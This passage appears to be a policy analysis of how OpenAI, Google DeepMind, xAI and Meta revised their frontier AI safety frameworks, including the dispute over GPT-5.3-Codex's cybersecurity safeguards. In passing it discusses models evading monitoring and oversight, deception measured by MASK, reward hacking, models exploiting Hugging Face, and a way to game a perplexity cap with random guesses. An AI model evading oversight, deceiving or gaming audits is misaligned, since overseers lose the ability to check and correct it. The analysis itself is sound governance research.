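Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had made the acknowledgement and shared the information, so the clause weakened the framework without making it much vaguer. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post that announced version 2, gives a fair account of the change and sets out most of these conditions. In the change log, OpenAI describes the change less well, as an effort to "clarify our focus on marginal risk", even though the exception was not in the beta.

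OpenAI made other parts of the framework more specific. The beta defined catastrophic risk partly as severe harm to "many individuals", whereas version 2 refers to the death or grave injury of thousands. Version 2 also has a table of the safeguards required at each threshold. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, wrote that version 2 was clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But he said it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

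OpenAI published version 2 after most of the main trackers had started and before California's law took effect, so fear of the law's fines is unlikely to explain the edits. But the monitoring hypothesis explains them only partly. OpenAI said it was releasing models more often and needed tests it could run at that pace, which is a straightforward reason to drop a testing trigger and exempt minor variants, though it explains the conditions on outside access less well. A company that mainly wanted to give trackers less to check would also be unlikely to add a table of required safeguards, which the Midas Project later used against OpenAI.

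### The cybersecurity row

The disputed requirement is in the table's row for models with High cybersecurity capability. A model reaches this threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The next column describes two risks:

- Attackers could carry out far more attacks, upsetting the balance between attack and defence.
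- "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model could get around OpenAI's own controls, such as its monitoring. Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The last column lists the safeguards. OpenAI must have strong security controls and protection against misuse by customers. Before "large-scale internal deployment", it must also have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues harmful goals of its own. The column does not mention autonomy.

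### How the dispute unfolded

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted chief executive Sam Altman calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". However, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, said that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but was treating it as High and "activating the associated safeguards".

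Later in the report, OpenAI gave its interpretation of the cybersecurity row. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company considered the extra safeguards necessary only when High cybersecurity capability came with long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also acknowledged in the report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

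The Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the required misalignment safeguards. If true, the release violated California's frontier AI law as well as OpenAI's own promise. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary.

OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the Midas Project had misread it, and that it had tried to clarify the intended meaning in the safety report. Its evidence that the model lacked autonomy came from "proxy evaluations", confirmed by internal experts including the Safety Advisory Group. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

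The Midas Project answered that an older and less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler and AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

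### Was the wording ambiguous?

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The safeguards in its table are labeled "risk-specific", and OpenAI says it chooses them by working out how each risk could arise in a particular deployment. If a model can't act alone for long, it can't create the risk that depends on autonomy, so there would be no reason to guard against that risk.

The critics have the better argument, though. The requirement for misalignment safeguards already has one condition, that the internal deployment is large-scale, and OpenAI could have added autonomy as another but didn't. A separate table, on long-range autonomy, also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has High capability in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity row applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat this rule. OpenAI could reply that the separate table lists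 only "potential" responses, while the cybersecurity row makes one of them compulsory. That is possible, but most people wouldn't read the row that way.

The two readings are closer in practice than they look, because an appendix to version 2 lists a lack of autonomous capability among five kinds of argument that can show misalignment safeguards are adequate. OpenAI could therefore have accepted the critics' reading and still argued that GPT-5.3-Codex met the requirement.

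The two readings differ in how much OpenAI has to prove. Critics think it needs convincing evidence that the model can't act autonomously, while OpenAI thinks the requirement doesn't apply until there is evidence that the model can. Proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts might be too weak for the first standard but adequate for the second. Clearer wording would have settled which standard applied, but outsiders would still have needed a reliable test of autonomy to check whether OpenAI had met it.

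Trackers also have difficulty with the phrase "large-scale internal deployment" because it refers to use within OpenAI, not to the public release. Many OpenAI employees presumably use its best coding model, but the Midas Project could not observe how many did or when they started.

### What the unclear wording did

The wording gave OpenAI a defence but did not prevent bad publicity, since the allegation reached the press within days. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model's release. In the model of the monitored promise, a promise is vague if a company is unlikely to be caught breaking it. OpenAI's promise was specific enough for a tracker to allege a breach, though OpenAI could deny it because the wording was unclear.

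OpenAI also narrowed the promise without editing the framework. It put the autonomy condition in a report on one model, so someone who read only the framework would still have found no such condition among the required safeguards. Zhu explains that California requires developers to publish a modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days of any material modification. An interpretation may not count as a modification, and a tracker that compared successive versions of the framework would not find it.

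OpenAI apparently did not revise the disputed row in the following months. In May it published a separate document on legal compliance, where it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August it announced a rewrite of the framework itself, but did not present this as a response to the Midas Project. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

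OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's new safeguards to its models' exploitation of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical cybersecurity threshold. The post is more specific than the framework in places. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI was thus publishing precise operating rules while under heavy scrutiny, but in a blog post that it could replace more easily than its framework.

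In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, announced in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level, but it still linked to the version 2 announcement, so the update had apparently not been made. Because OpenAI had written "expect to" instead of "will", it could say that it had broken no promise.

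Version 2 has a firmer rule for Critical models, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI first said that it could not rule out Critical capability, it announced stricter controls and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Later in August it said that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run remained on hold. Whether these substantial delays amounted to the promised halt depends on when OpenAI had "specified" the safeguards, and it could argue that it had done so the day it announced the stricter controls.

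The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated description of how its models should behave, but no new framework. The disputed row therefore seems to have stayed the same for about nine months after the allegation. This is only weak evidence against the monitoring hypothesis, because a company that can already interpret a sentence in its own favour has little need to loosen it. The rewrite will be more informative. Adding long-range autonomy as a condition would make the requirement clearer and less demanding, while requiring only "appropriate" safeguards would be much closer to what the hypothesis predicts.

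### Does version 2 guarantee anything?

Coggins and colleagues (2025) had already criticised version 2 in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object or text allows people to do. They coded whether the framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows particular actions, rather than ranking its verbs from "must" to "may". They also compared the framework's coverage with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of possible harms from AI.

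They concluded that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks, encourages the release of systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

The finding about coverage is true but not very damaging, because OpenAI designed the framework for a few extreme risks and says it handles others elsewhere. It moved persuasion, for instance, to its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. The claim about encouragement seems too strong. OpenAI removed the "medium" level from version 2, and permitting the release of a model below High is not the same as encouraging it.

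The finding about the chief executive is the most solid. Under version 2, the chief executive or a delegate makes every final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group. The board of directors can reverse these decisions. However, the beta also let OpenAI's leaders decide without the group, so this power doesn't show that the framework became looser. Someone at the top could override almost any company's voluntary policy. The analysis is better evidence that such policies don't bind companies than that their wording is vague. The Midas Project could still compare the table with what OpenAI did, whoever had the power to approve it.

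### A precise limit on the wrong quantity

In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a much more measurable promise. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

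Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before seeing each new token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually followed, then

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 to the correct tokens in a two-token text. The product is 0.0625, and the perplexity is 4. The model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better predictions lower the perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

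An auditor with access to the model could check a promise not to go below a stated perplexity on an agreed text far more easily than a promise about "long-range autonomy". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, but he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate.

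A company could cheat by taking the model in the example and replacing its predictions half the time with random guesses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The probability it gave to each correct token would fall by almost exactly half, and its perplexity would rise from 4 to about 8. The company could then remove the random guesses and recover the original model with all its abilities.

Kaplan also argued that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This can make a model much better at writing software or attacking computer systems without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. OpenAI had warned in August that "reward hacking", in which models earn rewards without doing the intended task, creates increasingly serious risk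 as models grow more capable. The cybersecurity row's requirements are unclear, but it does describe a danger that OpenAI wants to prevent. An auditor could use perplexity to confirm precisely that a company had kept its promise, but would still know little about how dangerous its model was.

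## Google DeepMind and xAI: how numerical thresholds were reworded

Before OpenAI's leaders proposed a numerical limit on AI in November 2026, two competitors had removed numbers from their own frameworks. Google DeepMind removed a figure that helped define a dangerous speed-up in AI research. xAI, which makes the Grok models, removed a limit on how often a model could lie in a test. Both companies revised their frameworks while the tracker SaferAI was scoring them, so we can see which passages it criticised and what the companies later did with them.

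### SaferAI's scores

In a study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

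The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%, and G42, an Emirati company that SaferAI had helped with its framework, came third with 24%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%. The benchmark is demanding, because the older industries had decades to develop their practices. But a framework that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done much better by copying their competitors.

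Discretionary language accounts for part of the shortfall, because "we may consider" earned fewer points than "we will". For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk was "material and unjustifiable", which leaves it free to do nothing. Other commitments are weak even without a hedge. Several developers judge their own risk relative to their competitors' models, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow. Many promise to develop safeguards later without saying what they will be. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, because most developers relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to an attacker would be meaningful.

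Developers were more precise about protecting their models from theft, where the best score was 74%, than about safeguards against misuse, where it was 40%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can borrow established cybersecurity standards, while nothing similar exists for misuse of AI. If they are right, some of the vagueness comes from an immature science and would exist even without trackers.

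Smaller developers also did surprisingly well, with a company outside the leading five scoring highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. One possible reason is that a company with weaker AI models is less likely to have to act on an ambitious promise. In the model of the monitored promise, this lowers the chance of breach and so makes precise wording less risky.

### Google DeepMind drops its baseline

Google DeepMind built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", the thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the first version in May 2024. Version 2.0 followed in February 2025, and *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025) described it as having stronger security protocols. Version 3.0 came out in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026.

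Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's scores for five kinds of change in version 3.0. The table shows one example of each and what happened to it in version 3.1.

| Subject | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up in AI progress | "Substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Same as 3.0 |
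| Who reviews safety decisions | Three named councils | "The appropriate governance function" | Same as 3.0, plus a section on governance that names no body |
| Revising a safety case | "Will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | "May be updated as a result of post-market monitoring" |
| Evidence collected after release | Four kinds, including misuse incidents | "Post-market monitoring" | Monitoring, "including information about incidents" |
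| Competitors' models | No clause | One factor in deciding whether a risk is acceptable | Same as 3.0 |

The first row is the clearest case of vaguer wording. The "2x" was only an example, so Google DeepMind could have argued that the real limit was higher, but the baseline dates were harder to dispute. Suppose AI progress ran at 10 units a year from 2020 to 2024, rose to 15 in 2025 and reached 20 in 2026. Against the old baseline, the pace had doubled by 2026. The new wording sets no baseline, so the company could compare 2026 with 2025 and find an increase of only a third. It could also choose a slower period from before 2020, which would make the threshold stricter, so removing the baseline made the promise vaguer but not clearly weaker.

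A smaller edit to the same threshold did weaken it. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development in this way. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. A model able to do this would no longer cross the threshold until someone had used it and progress had sped up. The new condition is no harder to check, but it gives less warning.

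Anthropic added detail to its own threshold for automated research in 2026, so the difficulty of measuring AI progress can't fully explain why Google DeepMind removed its baseline.

Google DeepMind's biological and cyber thresholds also lost detail. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 2.0 referred to specific dangers, such as a self-replicating weapon, and had two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks. In version 3.0, a model crosses the single cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional harm on a severe scale, and only Google DeepMind can say how much uplift is sufficient.

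The loss of the three councils matters a little less than it first appears, because version 2.0 named them only as examples. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes it as saying that "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the three councils would approve plans for responding to a dangerous model, and an "and/or" in the list meant that one of them might be enough. But Google DeepMind also gave one of them, its AGI Safety Council, the job of periodically reviewing how the company carried out these plans, and without a named body, outsiders can't ask whether that review took place.

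The clause on competitors mainly weakens the commitment. If another public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google DeepMind may count the extra risk from its own release as low. Outsiders could check part of this argument, since both models would be public, but they could not see how much weight the company gave it against the other factors on its list.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind also added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research. Zhu counted 32 material changes in this revision. Of these, 17 weakened or removed commitments, seven strengthened them and eight added new ones.

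The company's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), gave a more flattering picture. It described the new threat of manipulation and the wider reviews, and said that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its capability thresholds. Few readers would guess from that word that one threshold had lost its only number, though it may have meant that the thresholds now focused on the most serious dangers. Zhu found that the announcement fully identified three of the seven strengthened commitments and none of the 17 weakened ones.

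### What version 3.1 strengthened

The next revision was better. Of the 27 material changes Zhu found in version 3.1, ten strengthened a commitment, eleven added one and only six weakened one. Several of the improvements in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are substantial:

- **Security.** For models that cross the biological, cyber or manipulation thresholds, the company raised its recommended protection from "level 2" to "level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Its examples include background checks and a team that can respond to incidents at any hour.
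- **Earlier warnings.** It added lower thresholds for models that could cause significant but not severe harm, one for biological and similar weapons and one for models able to evade basic oversight.
- **Models that might resist control.** Version 3.0 called this section "illustrative only" and said that automated monitoring "may be applied". Google DeepMind now says it "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" once a model reaches the relevant threshold, and will add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable.

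One of the most useful edits in version 3.1 was to delete "for example". In version 3.0, Google DeepMind would accept the risk from a model that had crossed a threshold "if, for example" its safeguards met certain conditions, so the company could also have accepted the risk for some other reason. Version 3.1 makes the conditions mandatory, although they still depend on the company's own judgement.

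Version 3.1 also has an itemised changelog, unlike version 3.0, but the changelog omits a change to the rule on revisions. Google DeepMind had promised that the framework "will be updated at least once a year", and now promises only that the framework "will be reviewed". Outsiders could check whether a new version had appeared within twelve months, but a review can take place in private and change nothing. Zhu found that the company fully identified eight of the ten strengthened commitments in its account of the changes and, again, none of the weakened ones.

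*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, judged the new version an improvement but called its governance section thin. The section says Google has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" with clearly defined responsibilities, but doesn't name who holds them.

### xAI's draft and its replacement

xAI (2025) published its framework in February 2025 as a draft, which it expected to apply only to "future models not currently in development". It planned to release an updated version within three months. The update appeared on 20 August, about three months late.

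In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4. The Fortune article *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) drew attention to the missing documents. Stelling and colleagues treat the omission as a broken promise, because xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. They add that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber capability thresholds, and that the August version no longer contained the draft's capability thresholds.

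This sequence fits the monitoring hypothesis, since xAI removed checkable thresholds soon after journalists had criticised its openness. But it fits at least as well with the idea that companies loosen a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, because a model had just crossed a threshold. The criticism and the crossing happened in the same month, so their timing can't show which mattered more. If Grok 4 was already in development in February, xAI could also have argued that the thresholds never applied to it.

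SaferAI lowered xAI's scores for several other changes in the August version:

- In February, xAI had committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. In August, it said only that it "may also provide" vetted red teams or government agencies with unredacted versions of what it published. Reading a report on safeguards is a poor substitute for trying to break them.
- In February, xAI had said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain circumstances. In August, this became "may notify".
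- xAI had used "would" for many of its commitments in the draft, and it replaced this with "may" throughout.

xAI's draft is a weak baseline because "would" described what the company expected to do with models that did not yet exist. Some loosening was perhaps inevitable once the text applied to real products. Even so, if xAI meant to keep its promise of outside testing, it could have changed "would" to "will".

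Zhu found improvements here too. Of 34 material changes between February and August, 17 weakened or removed a commitment, ten strengthened one and seven added one. But xAI did not publish an account of its changes, then or after any other revision. Two days later, it replaced the August file with a slightly different one under the same date. The new file no longer listed "AISI" (a government AI safety institute) among the organisations that had helped identify topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu did not consider that edit material, but only someone who had kept both files could have noticed it.

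### A limit on lying

xAI's August framework had numbers of its own. The company would deploy a model only if its "dishonesty rate" was below 1 in 2 on MASK, a set of questions that measures whether a model faithfully reports its beliefs when it has an incentive to lie. For misuse, it set a limit of 1 in 20 on the share of restricted queries that a model could answer.

In the framework's opening, xAI (2025) introduced the "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" that it "may utilize". A reader could reasonably wonder whether xAI had committed to these limits or only listed some that it might apply.

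Critics could still test precise numbers. A post on AI Lab Watch's blog, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The version on the forum LessWrong also complained that xAI had not reported whether it met the 1-in-20 limit. The post called both thresholds nearly meaningless, which would make compliance with them little evidence of safety.

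The criticism of the MASK limit seems right. A model that lied in 49 out of 100 cases would have passed. The limit was very easy to check, but it required almost nothing of xAI and was based on a measure only loosely related to the danger. xAI had said it planned to add thresholds tied to other tests, which would have been a sensible response.

Instead, xAI removed the limit. According to Zhu, xAI says in the version of 30 June 2026 that it decides whether each risk is acceptable by applying an acceptance criterion "incorporating a margin of security". Even an outsider who knew a model's exact dishonesty rate could no longer tell whether xAI had broken its promise. The wording is therefore vaguer in the full sense, but the old limit was so lax that it is hard to say whether the new promise is less strict.

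xAI does not seem to have removed the limit because it had stopped using the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published less than three months earlier, describes a modified version of MASK as the company's measure of deception. xAI could therefore have kept the test and set a stricter limit.

### Borrowed language

The June 2026 text borrows terms from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In a footnote, xAI (2026) credits terminology to the Code's safety and security chapter, and the new acceptance criterion refers to "systemic risk", the term European law uses for the dangers of the most capable models. The change therefore seems to be at least partly an attempt to describe the company's process in words a regulator would recognise.

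The timing supports this explanation over two others, fear of Californian fines and criticism from trackers. xAI published another version at the end of December 2025, after the AI Lab Watch post and just before California's law took effect, and that version kept the MASK limit. If fear of fines had been the main reason to remove the limit, xAI would probably have done so then. The criticism did not immediately lead xAI to remove it either. Zhu found nine material changes in the December revision, one of which weakened a commitment, and 44 in the June revision, 24 of which weakened or removed something.

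Still, a company can use the Code's vocabulary and keep its numbers. xAI could have written, "Our acceptance criterion for deception is a rate below 1 in 10," which would have fit the Code's language equally well. Legal drafting can explain why xAI rewrote the passage, but not why the new version has no number.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the same combination at five leading developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI. As American and European deadlines approached, the five published fuller frameworks, but these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

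### Did low scores lead to clearer text?

SaferAI first published ratings in October 2024, so most versions of both frameworks appeared after a tracker had begun grading the companies. But the ratings can't show how the companies responded over time. The first round covered everything a developer had published, while the 2025 study covered only frameworks. The study's revision tables also list only the criteria on which a company's score fell. They omit its total score before the revision and any criteria on which it gained, although Zhu found that both companies had strengthened some commitments.

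Stelling and colleagues published their study in December 2025, and Google DeepMind released version 3.1 four months later. The company clearly improved one of the five criticised passages in the table, by again mentioning incidents as a source of post-release evidence. It dropped "if deemed necessary" from the passage on safety cases but kept "may". The vague baseline, the unnamed reviewers and the clause on competitors all remained.

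Google DeepMind made some of its largest improvements where it was already doing well. SaferAI had given it 75% for the security goals it attached to its thresholds, and it made those goals stricter in version 3.1. It had scored only 10% for describing its governance to outsiders. Possibly in response, it added a section that would count as present on any checklist but contains almost no information. Hajin Kim's explanation for vague sustainability reports may also apply here.

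xAI had the lowest score of the twelve for treating risks, at 5%. Its next large revision removed one of the few numbers in its framework, although SaferAI's method rewards numbers. The embarrassment of a low score was apparently too small to make xAI more precise, or some other pressure outweighed it.

Low scores did not reliably lead to clearer or vaguer text. Google DeepMind mostly ignored the specific criticisms while tightening other passages, and xAI became vaguer about a limit that critics had called too weak, not imprecise. With two companies and no comparison group, it would be easy to miss a modest effect in either direction.

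These edits also don't show that either company became less careful. Stelling and colleagues warn that a developer may strengthen its internal processes while simplifying what it publishes, or make impressive promises for its reputation and then not keep them. Google DeepMind's three councils may still review every dangerous model. xAI released Grok 4 without the results it had promised, but it also used external tests that its framework only said it "may" use. Stelling and colleagues think that outsiders will need independent audits to tell how careful a company is, whether its framework is thin or detailed.

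## Meta and Microsoft: rewriting once frameworks carry legal duties

In early 2026, Meta and Microsoft rewrote safety frameworks they had first published voluntarily. By then, California required large companies that train the most powerful models to publish a framework and could fine them for breaking it. The EU also had its own rules.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing "how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally.

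The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version with "a justification for that modification". A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for this penalty.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies one way to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. Signatories "commit to adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, and this framework should ensure that the risks from their models are "acceptable". According to Zhu, signatories must also assess the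 framework at least every twelve months. Each update needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office the update within five business days.

Neither set of rules requires a company to list every commitment it has changed. Zhu argues that a general statement, such as that safeguards have become less prescriptive, can satisfy both. He wants developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California's law also leaves companies to judge which edits need explaining, because it does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025).

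### Why a legal duty could push wording either way

Under SB 53, a precise promise can expose a company to more legal risk than a vague one. In a hypothetical case, a developer promises to hold back any model that correctly answers more than 20 of 100 questions about biological weapons. If it then released a model that answered 25 correctly, it would have broken its framework and could face a fine. If the framework had instead said that the developer "sets thresholds by weighing expert judgement about serious concerns", the attorney general would struggle to show that the same release broke that promise. Yet both versions probably meet the law's requirement to describe how the company approaches thresholds.

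The $1 million fine is small, less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company covered, although a state lawsuit would also bring bad publicity. Private parties can't sue over a broken framework, whereas they could sue over environmental claims under Canada's greenwashing law.

The risk of detection may matter more. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These employees can see things that trackers can't, such as whether a company has begun "large-scale internal deployment" of a model. In the model of the monitored promise, this makes companies more likely to be caught breaking promises about their internal conduct, which they could previously word precisely with fairly little risk.

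But the law also requires companies to address all ten subjects, so they can't remove everything they have said about safety, as the Canadian oil sands group did. They also may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about their compliance. The ban on misleading statements should discourage text that sounds firm but commits the company to nothing, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

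That minimum could have been higher. An earlier analysis by a California Assembly committee describes amendments that would have required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeded them. The final law requires developers to describe how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" and to summarize their risk assessments and the results. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, to address opposition to the bill. When Anthropic announced its compliance plan, it praised the law for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures".

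SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider "external verifiability" when it recommends changes to the definitions that determine which companies the law covers, but the law has no similar test for what those companies promise.

### Meta's "Deploy with mitigations"

Meta published version 2 of its framework, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect. In version 1.1, as quoted by Zhu, Meta wrote that if a model reached the "high" risk threshold, "we will not release the frontier AI externally". Version 2 allows release if safeguards are "defined, implemented and validated" to reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

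Meta openly stated in its changelog that the measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the measure for "critical" models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". When Google DeepMind described its last two revisions, it did not fully identify any of the commitments it had weakened.

The change for high-risk models is smaller than it sounds, because version 1.1 also called for safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate levels, presumably so that Meta could release the model afterwards. The default changed from prohibiting release to allowing it on a condition. Meta also lowered its main standard for a dangerous model from one that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to one that would "substantially contribute to" it, so more models should now need safeguards.

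The change for critical models is more serious, and the new wording is vaguer. Meta allows development to continue in its table of thresholds if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which the table does not define. On the next pages, Meta says that safeguards must first reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta kept training a critical model, an outsider could not be sure which of these two tests applied.

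Elsewhere, Meta added numbers:

| Subject | Meta's test | How firmly it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | A 75% success rate, with ten attempts allowed, in any category of simple hacking challenges | Triggers harder tests, and blocks the planned deployment until they are complete |
| Biological weapons | At least 80% safe responses on a test called BioTIER, and 40% when testers try to defeat the safeguards | "As an illustrative example" |
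| Honesty | At least 40% on MASK, the test xAI also used | Also illustrative, and "subject to revision" |
| Faster AI research | Models master new benchmarks in several fields within six months, at least twice in 18 months | "A reasonable means" of judging whether progress has sped up |

The cyber test is the best of these. If a model solves a challenge on a fraction p of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

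1 − (1 − p)^10

This exceeds 75% when p is about 0.13, so a model that failed 87% of the time could trigger the harder tests. That makes the rule cautious as well as precise.

The biological test is much laxer. A model could give unsafe responses to 60% of the attacks and still pass. The figures help outsiders understand Meta's thinking, but because Meta calls them illustrative, it could argue that missing them would not break a promise. That leaves a regulator little to enforce.

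Still, Meta's additions fit poorly with the idea that legal liability makes companies delete numbers. Meta adopted a MASK figure less than three months before xAI removed its own. Meta's research threshold also used the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which Google DeepMind had adopted when it dropped its baseline, but Meta added a footnote explaining how it would measure the acceleration. Google DeepMind made its change shortly before SB 53 became law, while Meta and xAI made theirs after it took effect. The law therefore can't by itself explain why Meta added a number and xAI removed one.

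Zhu counted 81 material changes in Meta's revision. Of these, 57 added commitments, 13 strengthened existing ones and 11 weakened them. Meta promised a "preparedness report" with each new frontier release, a published description of how its models should behave, and protection for employees who report breaches. It also named the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people responsible for decisions. Many of these additions cover the same subjects as SB 53, so the law probably prompted some of them.

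Meta's wording is sometimes looser than the law's. The company says it will give authorities summaries of its assessments of internal risks "as appropriate", while SB 53 requires them every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company gives the state in writing. This hedge does little harm because Meta has to follow the law anyway, but it would matter more in a promise that goes beyond the law.

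The changelog also leaves out part of the framework's history. The original version 1.1 covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, according to the copy of Meta's text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Zhu found that by late March 2025 Meta had replaced the file, under the same version number, with one that no longer covered models that only matched them. In the 2026 changelog, Meta gives only the narrower wording as its old definition. The new definition covers any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, nearly the same cutoff as California's, and is clearer than either earlier text.

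Overall, the changelog fully identified 27 of the 81 changes. Meta's openness about "Do not release" was therefore not typical of the whole revision.

*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, Meta's April 2026 announcement, calls the new version "more rigorous". That is fair for its testing and reporting, but not for its rule on critical models. Meta published the announcement alongside a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark. Meta may have dropped the ban because it feared a fine, but it is at least as plausible that it wanted more freedom to release such models.

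### Microsoft's longer intervals

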